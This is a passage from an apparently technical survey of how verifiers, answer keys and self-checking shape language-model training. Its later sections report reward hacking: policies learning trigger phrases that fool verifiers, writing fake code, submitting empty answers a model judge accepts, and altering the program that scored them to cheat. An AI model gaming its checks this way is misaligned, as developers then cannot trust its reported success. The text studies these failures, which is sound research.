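- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The executor runs the program on the proposed input, so "abc" and "Abc" both count as correct.
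- **Induction:** given several inputs with their outputs, write a program that produces them. Further pairs, which the solver hasn't seen, serve as tests.

Before a task enters training, the executor confirms that the program runs without errors and gives the same output each time. The policy then attempts the task several times. The reward for proposing it is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if none do. If two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75, and if all eight succeed, it is 0. The reward is highest when only one attempt succeeds. Such tasks are harder than those with a pass rate of 0.5, where a single verdict carries the most information.

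The process started from one program that returns its input unchanged, and used no problems written by people. On mathematics and programming benchmarks, it raised the average scores of three models trained for programming by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The models had already learned mathematics and programming from human text in pre-training, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training.

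Of the methods here, Absolute Zero comes closest to turning computing power alone into both problems and answers, but it covers only a narrow range of tasks. The executor can produce answers only to questions about what a program does, and the program has to be short and give the same result every time. The executor doesn't test whether a task is worth learning from, and the proposer's reward measures only difficulty, so a pointless puzzle can score as well as one that teaches a useful skill.

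## When checking is easier than producing

Game rules, proof checkers, answer keys and program executors provide verdicts that the policy can't provide itself. Most tasks have no such checker. To train on the policy's attempts at those tasks, a developer needs a model to judge them, perhaps the policy itself, and this helps only if the model can recognize a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Many people expect that it can, because checking often seems easier than doing. Computer science has a precise version of this idea, but it applies to far fewer cases than the informal one.

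### What NP promises

A completed 9 × 9 sudoku is correct if it keeps the printed clues and each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Checking the rows, columns and boxes takes 27 × 9 = 243 cell reads. A puzzle with 51 blanks can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A good solver skips almost all of them, but no known method for solving grids of any size keeps the work from growing exponentially with the size of the grid in the worst case.

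The work of checking grows much more slowly. An N × N grid takes 3N² readings to check, so doubling the side of the grid only quadruples the work. Computer scientists call such growth *polynomial* because the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the P versus NP question as whether every problem that can be verified in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most specialists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

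Even if they are right, the result would concern how work grows with the size of the problem, and we could infer little from it about any one 9 × 9 grid. NP also includes many easy problems, such as sorting a list. Most importantly, the definition assumes that an exact test of a solution already exists. A program that counts spelling mistakes is an exact test of spelling, but no one has written an exact test for a good essay, so we can't use NP to conclude that essays are either easy or hard to check.

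### The dispute over checking in general

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people take the intuition that checking is easier than producing from NP and apply it too widely. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it supports the intuition only for those problems. As a counterexample, Wentworth points out that it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, such as `print("hello")`, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

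One commenter on the post defended the intuition that checking is easier than producing. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and exposing fraud often takes a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter argued that the halting example depends on awkward cases that a customer can refuse. Someone who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for a clearer one, just as someone who orders a pile of sand more than 6 inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler.

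Wentworth's side replied that a verifier has to handle whatever it receives, and an adversary will look for the inputs that fool it, which are the ones nobody thinks to reject. On this view, reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. The first commenter answered that security holes may be hard to find, but are usually easy to confirm once someone else points them out, and that AI systems could do that. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike likewise argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people miss many bugs in a large body of code, but can judge a suspected bug much more easily than they can find it. Another commenter objected that confirming bugs one at a time never shows that none are left.

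Others in the thread thought the halting example left something out. The customer could ask the programmer to prove that the program halts, and reject any proof that was too hard to follow. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two primes, such as 89 and 97, but hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of two primes unless its maker also supplies the factors. One commenter pointed out that the meaning of "generate" had changed from finding a solution to a given problem to finding a problem that has a given solution. The second is usually trivial, but it is useful. SWE-smith relies on it to plant bugs whose fixes are already known.

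*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of Wentworth's disagreement about AI with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to the view, which Wentworth attributes to Christiano, that checking is generally easier than producing. Wentworth believes that most goods in an ordinary house have flaws the buyer never notices, so their makers have no reason to fix them. For example, Wentworth has no idea how to write a test for which fridge best serves the buyer's own long-term values. A commenter replied that this has little to do with complexity, since anyone who could write a function that scored a fridge could easily choose one by scoring them all and taking the best. Another commenter noted that buyers benefit from other people's work even though they inspect very little of it.

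The fridge example is a more serious obstacle to producing training data than the halting problem. A verifier can run each program for ten seconds and accept those that finish. It will never accept a program that runs forever, and although it wrongly rejects some slow ones, that only increases the compute needed per accepted example. Nothing similar works for fridges or essays, because no subset of them can be checked exactly. The point about adversaries also carries over, because training moves a policy towards whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake, even if the policy has no intent to fool it.

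### The gap as a measurable quantity

Whether a given model can check its own work is a question for experiment. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a numerical form. Let Q(f) be the average quality of the attempts that a model f produces, for example the share that are correct. A verifier g scores each attempt, and the scores change how much each attempt counts:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × weight(score from g).

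The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting change in average quality:

gap(f, g) = Q(f after reweighting by g) − Q(f).

Rejection sampling gives a weight of 1 to attempts above some score and 0 to the rest. If the policy learns to imitate the attempts that are kept well, training can raise its quality by about the size of the gap. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain by checking itself.

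Suppose a policy gets 40% of its attempts right, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct attempts and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of all attempts correctly and 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% wrongly. Of the attempts that survive, 32/50 = 64% are correct, so the gap is 24 points. In general, for a pass rate p and a verifier that accepts a share A of all attempts,

gap = p(1 − p) × J / A,

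where J is the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones, here 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A verifier that tosses a coin has a J of zero and produces no gap.

A policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also report a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

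Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model made 128 attempts at every problem and then judged each attempt once. On two sets of mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing from nearly all the ways of judging, although they solved a fair number of problems. For larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, at least when the model reasoned about an attempt before scoring it from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of that computing power. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

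On other tasks, the gap depended on what the check required.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | 4 × 4 sudoku: accuracy | 4 × 4 sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

For trivia, the gap stayed below one point at every size. A model that doesn't know who wrote a novel can't check a proposed author either, since both tasks need the same fact and reasoning can't supply it.

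A task that a short program can check easily may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Sudoku is the textbook case of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, and checking a 4 × 4 grid takes only 48 cell readings. But among the models tested, only the largest, with about 70 billion parameters, gained much from checking their own grids. Filtering nearly tripled the share of correct grids for the Qwen-2 model of that size. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models had seen plenty of mathematical checking in pre-training but little checking of sudoku. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size needed to benefit has probably fallen since.

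### Why reinforcement learning can beat imitation

A related puzzle arises when a model learns the verifier from data that people supply. Developers often have pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They can train the policy directly to make the preferred answers more probable, or they can train a reward model on the pairs, sample new attempts from the policy, and use reinforcement learning to train the policy to score higher under the reward model. The second method takes more steps but usually gives better results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask how this is possible, since the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that the extra steps can only lose information. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the pairs, and the policy's own samples add none.

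They prove that, under idealized conditions, the two routes end at the same policy. Any policy can serve as a reward model if the reward for an attempt is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. If all reward models have this form, finding the one that best fits the pairs is the same task as finding the best-fitting policy. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers then produces a policy in which

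probability of an attempt ∝ exp(reward) = exp(log probability) = probability,

which is the policy that direct training would have found.

Swamy and colleagues looked for the condition that fails in practice. They argue that for many tasks a good verifier is simpler than a good policy, and so takes less data to learn, even when both are neural networks of the same design. A few dozen labelled grids might be enough for a model to learn that a sudoku may not repeat a digit in a row, but far too few for it to learn how to solve one. Reinforcement learning can then use computing power, instead of more labels, to search for a policy that satisfies the learned rule. This search also excludes policies that fit the labelled pairs but satisfy no simple rule.

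Swamy and colleagues tested this simple-verifier account against three other explanations: that reinforcement learning keeps the policy closer to its starting point, that fresh samples make the optimization easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. They used people's preferences to train models from the Pythia family to summarize text. Both routes used the same data, starting model and optimizer, and the reward model's design differed from the policy's by a single added layer. The experiments gave evidence that none of the three other explanations fully accounted for the longer route's advantage, and they gave the least evidence against the simple-verifier account. This support is modest because it comes from one task and one family of models. If the account is right, the longer route has no such advantage where judging an answer is as hard to learn as writing one.

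Unlike a policy that judges itself, an answer key or a program executor adds something the original data didn't contain, so this limit on information doesn't apply to it.

### What a model gains by checking itself

A model can still improve this way, because its first attempt doesn't use everything it has learned. Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues call the process *sharpening*. In their theory, the model's score for an attempt is the probability it gives that attempt. According to Song and colleagues' summary, Huang's group proved that training on the filtered attempts is optimal under certain conditions on coverage, which roughly means the model must already produce good answers often enough.

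Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.3 and each of seventy others 0.01. A single attempt produces the top answer 30% of the time. If the model makes 16 attempts and keeps the most probable, it ends up with the top answer 1 − 0.7¹⁶ = 99.7% of the time. After training on the results, it produces that answer about as often in a single attempt. Training has stored the result of the search in the model's parameters but added no new facts, so if the top answer was wrong, the model is now wrong nearly every time.

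In Feng and colleagues' experiment with matrices, sharpening would make the model reliably produce the answers it already favours, leaving its accuracy near 19%, whereas a perfect check reached 60% by choosing among the same candidates. Likewise, a filter helps against model collapse to the extent that its verdicts differ from the generator's own preferences and are right when they do.

Self-checking also becomes much less useful after a few rounds of training. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters repeatedly judge their own answers to school mathematics problems and train on the results. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, as it often does in RLVR. A likely reason for the fall is that the models failed to recognize correct answers they seldom gave, and so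 filtered them out. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap could account for, because training also taught them to put their answers in the required format.

### Majority votes as a reward

Majority voting is a popular substitute for an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The vote clearly carries information, since it made DeepSeek-R1-Zero noticeably more accurate on the AIME. Some methods use the vote as a reward. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) describes how they apply reinforcement learning directly to the test problems, with the majority answers as labels.

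A majority-vote reward makes its errors on questions where the most common answer is wrong. If 7 of 16 attempts give the right answer, 5 agree on a wrong one and 4 are scattered, the vote accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one, as a perfect answer key would. If instead 7 agree on a wrong answer and 5 are right, it rejects every correct attempt and rewards the most common mistake. Its J is 1 in the first case and negative in the second. Training therefore pushes the policy towards whichever answer was already most common. If the right answer leads on 70% of the questions, and learning on one question doesn't affect the others, accuracy can rise to at most 70%.

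In practice, training on one question affects the answers to others. Skills learned where the vote is right may help elsewhere. But the reward measures only agreement, and the surest way to agree is to give the same answer to everything. A policy that answered "0" to every question would always match the vote, and GRPO couldn't correct it because a unanimous group gives it no training signal. A short run on a small set of problems that the model mostly gets right may improve the model and stop before this happens. A long run on a large, varied set is at greater risk because it includes more questions on which the vote is wrong and gives the policy more time to drift.

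### Adding a little outside checking

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses by relying on its own verdicts. The main test was a family of logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "we are both knights". If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had said something false, so Bob must be a knave. That makes Ann's statement true, so she is a knight. A proposed solution is easy to check statement by statement, but the number of possible solutions doubles with each added person.

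The model received only the puzzles. It wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly, and discarded those on which its verdicts disagreed too much. Qi and colleagues then trained it to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected. For comparison, they replaced the model's verdicts with the true answers, which they call an oracle. The results for Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, were as follows.

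| Training | Accuracy, 2 to 8 people | Accuracy, 6 to 8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round of self-checking | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Three rounds of self-checking (best result) | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One round with the oracle | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| One round of self-checking, then one with the oracle | 53.2% | 30.2% |

A single round of self-checking thus produced about 60% of the gain from a single round with the true answers. More rounds helped only a little, and some settings in the third round lowered accuracy. Adding one oracle round after the first round of self-checking raised accuracy by 12.5 points, much more than two further rounds of self-checking did. A second round of self-checking before the oracle round didn't help, and the final accuracy was 52.6%. The oracle round counts as "a little" outside checking only because it happened once, and it still required true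 answers for the training puzzles.

The results depended heavily on model size. A version with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. One with 12 billion reached 52.8% when it could criticize and revise its solutions over several turns, compared with 53.6% with the oracle. At that size, on puzzles this easy to check, the oracle added almost nothing. On ordinary reasoning problems, however, self-checking brought only modest gains and sometimes made results worse.

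Outside checking can be done on problems other than the one the developer cares about. Yoshiyama and colleagues took difficult programming problems and assumed that no verifier for them existed. For each one, an 8-billion-parameter model invented simpler related problems, each with a reference program and test inputs. A Python interpreter ran the reference program to get the correct outputs, and the model trained on its own attempts at the invented problems. For example, if the target problem involved the greatest common divisor of a group of numbers, an invented one might ask for the largest number that divides at least K of them.

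The model that invented the problems received the highest reward when half of the attempts at them succeeded. This training raised the average share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the target problems. It failed where the starting model almost never found the right answer. The interpreter confirmed what the invented programs did, but the model had to connect them to the target problems itself. It could do this only for problems it could already nearly solve.

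### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

A verifier that works on one policy may not work on a better one. Song and colleagues paired different generators and verifiers and found that the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined why. In that study, 15 models solved about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the same models judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers.

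Problem difficulty mainly affected whether the judges recognized correct solutions, which they did more often on easy problems. The generator's ability mainly affected whether they caught wrong ones, because a weak model's errors tend to be obvious, whereas a strong model's wrong answer usually comes with a plausible argument. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generators got stronger. The same judge rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

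If such a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from every generator, filtering raises a weak generator's accuracy from 50% to 74%, but a strong one's only from 80% to 81%. Filtering therefore narrows the difference between generators. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering with GPT-4o as the judge removed about three quarters of the difference between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

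A more capable judge is only a partial remedy. Judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging them when the problems were of medium difficulty, but extra ability made little difference on easy problems and helped on the hardest only above some threshold. With strong generators, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model, because neither helped much. These results fit Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with scale when a model judges itself, since the judge then improves along with the generator instead of falling behind as a fixed judge does.

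### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several judges may work when no single judge is good enough. Song and colleagues found that three ways of questioning the same 72-billion-parameter model gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately and 3.7 points when an attempt had to pass all three. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores of many reward models and model judges, using a method called Weaver. In that paper, unlike in Song's, a larger gap is worse. The gap is pass@k minus the accuracy of the selected answer, so it grows when the verifier fails to pick a correct answer that was among the attempts.

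Averaging the scores equally wastes much of their value, because some verifiers are far better than others. In a test with 33 verifiers, weighting them by reliability raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. But measuring reliability normally takes thousands of labelled answers, and a developer without an answer key hoped to avoid that labelling.

Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three verifiers give the right verdict 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. The first two then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The accuracies can be recovered from these agreement rates. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The square root of 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 is 0.8, so the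 first verifier's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%. This method needs labels only to estimate what share of answers is correct. Weaver uses labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, and drops the verifiers that seem least reliable.

With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics problems, 14.5 points above the model's first attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had extensive training for reasoning, scored 86.7%. Running dozens of large verifiers on every attempt takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a verifier with only 400 million parameters to imitate their combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%, so checking an answer once again takes much less computation than producing one.

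The extra information comes from outside the policy, from other models that learned from different data, including people's preferences, and make different mistakes. The calculation above depends on those mistakes being independent, but Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading model judges together carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Two judges that share a mistake agree more often, which can lead the method to overestimate their reliability. Weaver's tests also used the combined verifier only to choose among finished answers from a fixed model. A policy trained against it would have thousands of steps to find the mistakes its judges share.

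## What a verifier's errors do to training

A verifier can accept a wrong attempt (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct attempts it rejects. The harm to training depends on both rates, on how often the policy succeeds, and on whether the policy can learn what triggers the errors.

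### Filtering with a leaky check

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones, and a developer trains on whatever it accepts. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

p / (p + 0.02 × (1 − p)).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 2% of wrong ones. If half of the policy's attempts are correct, 98% of the accepted attempts are correct. That share falls to 34% when the policy's pass rate is 1%, and to 5% when it is 0.1%. At a pass rate of 1%, the policy makes 99 wrong attempts for every correct one, and the verifier accepts about two of them, so wrong attempts outnumber correct ones two to one in the training set. Sampling more attempts doesn't change this ratio. To restore the 98% share at that pass rate, the verifier could accept only about one wrong attempt in 5,000. False negatives do less harm to a filter, because they mainly increase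 the compute needed to get each correct example.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programs. They sampled solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on much larger test suites. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

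If a user resamples until a program passes the tests, accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share was lower for weaker models, and that some could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts. Wrong programs passed mostly on tasks with poor tests. They also became more likely to pass as attempts increased, because the model solves the easy tasks early, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on the hard tasks that remain. In one comparison of four models, the researchers assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model, even if compute were free.

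They suspect that the same ceiling applies to training data, so that a weak model with an imperfect verifier can't produce a dataset good enough to train a competitive reasoning model. They didn't train any models to test this. But the arithmetic creates a conflict for developers, because a policy learns the most from problems at the edge of its ability, which are also where a filter is least reliable.

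### How random errors slow learning

Reinforcement learning tolerates more errors than filtering does, because it compares attempts with one another and learns from failures too. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong attempt does so with probability FPR. The difference between their average rewards is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

the same J that determined the gap in the previous section. With an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30, J is 0.60.

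GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The verifier accepts a share A = FPR + J × p of all attempts, so the standard deviation is σ = √(A(1 − A)), and the average weights of correct and wrong attempts differ by J/σ. At p = 0.5 and the rates above, A is 0.40 and σ is 0.49. Correct attempts get an average weight of +0.61 and wrong ones −0.61, where a perfect verifier would give +1 and −1. For a single problem, Rad and colleagues derived the equation

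speed at which p rises = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p rises towards 1. If J is zero, p only drifts, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. An informative but noisy verifier therefore changes how fast the policy learns and not where it ends up. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

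The equation also implies that false positives do more harm on hard problems. When correct attempts are rare, a perfect verifier gives each one a very large weight, and passing incorrect attempts reduces that weight. At p = 0.01, a verifier with an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30 lets the policy learn at 19% of the speed it would reach with a perfect one. Swapping the two rates leaves J at 0.60 but lowers the speed to 13%.

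These results rest on strong assumptions. The verifier's chance of error must depend only on whether the attempt is correct. Training must continue for as long as needed, with no penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the policy (a *KL penalty*). With such a penalty, p settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J then means a lower final pass rate, and further training doesn't make up the difference.

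Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. They ran real tests on every attempt and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved at the first attempt |
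|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which fits the equation for a model that starts out failing most problems. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up. Truncation may also have contributed to the near-total loss at J = −0.1. A deteriorating model tends to write longer attempts, and those cut off at the token limit scored zero, which would have lowered J further.

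### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues varied both the rate and the pattern of errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, with 16 attempts at each, and reversed every test result for a randomly chosen share of the groups of attempts. Reversing a share e of verdicts gives J = 1 − 2e, so J is 0.8 at 10% and 0.4 at 30%. Without errors, the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in training. Late scores were within one percentage point of 0.890 at error rates up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

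At a 40% error rate the best score was 8 points lower than without errors, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. J is zero at 50%, but the model improved on its starting score. A separate penalty for answers without a code block remained intact, and the model continued to learn the format from it.

The pattern of errors also mattered. At a 10% error rate, reversing the verdicts on whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, almost the same as training without errors (0.884). Reversing verdicts on individual attempts gave 0.863, and reversing individual test results gave 0.852. The way GRPO calculates weights may explain this. If all 16 attempts in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Wrongly failing just one of them gives that correct attempt a weight of −3.9. However, most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

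Other experiments show that how much reward error training tolerates depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, and random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may have occurred because they left out GRPO's limit on the size of each update.

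*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama got worse in those subjects once 50% of the labels were corrupted, as did Qwen on graph problems. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the wrong answers.

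The source of a wrong answer key also matters. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes, and accuracy fell at every error rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. A key that contains an arbitrary wrong number does less harm, because hardly any attempt matches it and the whole group fails. If the key instead contains the policy's most common mistake, the verifier rewards that mistake and rejects every correct attempt, so J is negative for that question. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were right. Such mislabelling makes wrong keys look less harmful than they are.

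### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

If a coin toss decides every reward, J is zero and the policy shouldn't improve. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME. Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations.

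Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a choice with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Many random updates could therefore strengthen behaviors that are already common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which happens to work well for it in mathematics.

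The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards might then only have made memorized answers easier to retrieve. On a benchmark the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The third explanation is that a model already strong at a task can improve under almost any reward. Its supporters calculate that clipping has too small an effect to matter and point to similar gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that both models it tested improved with random rewards on some reasoning tasks that suited them well. It concluded that the match between model and task, not contamination alone, determines whether a model can withstand bad rewards.

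The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so the dispute remains open. The dispute weakens some of the evidence that training tolerates errors, including Lv's result, which also came from a Qwen model on MATH-500. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A developer can train the same model with random rewards as a control and credit the verifier only with the improvement beyond the control's.

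### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because no change in its behaviour makes them more likely. But if a verifier wrongly accepts every attempt with some recognizable feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Raising the verifier's score without doing the task better is called *reward hacking*.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can calculate the right answers, so they could add errors to a perfect verifier and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each problem. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems.

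| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.1% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any attempt containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
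| Accepts any attempt containing a word associated with programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the trigger was the polite opening word, the models learned to begin with it but otherwise reasoned mostly as before. Once every attempt contained the word, every attempt passed, so the groups no longer provided any training signal. Accepting approximate answers had the same effect, with the false positive rate (FPR) close to 100% by about step 50. The programming word did far more damage because the model also began to write imitation code and make up its output. At the start, an honest attempt was rewarded about one time in five, while an attempt with the trigger word was always rewarded. Training therefore reinforced this habit until the model could hardly add.

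J doesn't predict this collapse. A verifier that accepts every correct attempt has an FNR of zero, so its J is 1 − FPR, which can't be negative. The plateaus fit the theory, since J falls to zero once the verifier accepts everything. But the collapse happened because the wrong attempts that the verifier accepted shared a behaviour that displaced correct reasoning. The theory doesn't account for this because it assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of what the attempt contains.

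Egashira and colleagues then trained 51 more models with different three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how often the policy initially used the phrase and whether attempts containing it tended to be right or wrong. Rewarding a frequent phrase led to collapse if the phrase went with wrong answers and to a plateau if it went with right ones. Rarer phrases that went with wrong answers tended to die out before the policy could exploit them.

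A low error rate at the start of training is therefore little reassurance. A verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right answer rewarded half the range of wrong answers that a two-sided one did, but it did more harm, apparently because it taught the model to aim consistently too high or too low. The reliability of an error also matters, since the policy didn't exploit the programming word when the word worked only half the time.

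False negatives were much less dangerous, even when systematic. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved as usual, but with a delay.

These errors were artificial, but some real verifiers produce the same results. Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best true score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each result comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment with a model judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because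 the policy learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. When a policy could alter the program that scored it, 99.9% of its attempts ended up cheating and 1.2% solved the problem.

Not every false positive leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the errors that occur naturally in MBPP's original tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on other problems, and that they didn't become more common over 800 steps. Thin tests miss different cases in different tasks, so there may be no single way to exploit them all.

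A policy can also learn to cheat from its training data. In one study in the same survey, 1.2% of the examples used to prepare six models contained cheating, and two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A filter that lets such examples into the dataset can therefore cause cheating later, because the policy can learn a trick that it might not have found by itself.

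### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

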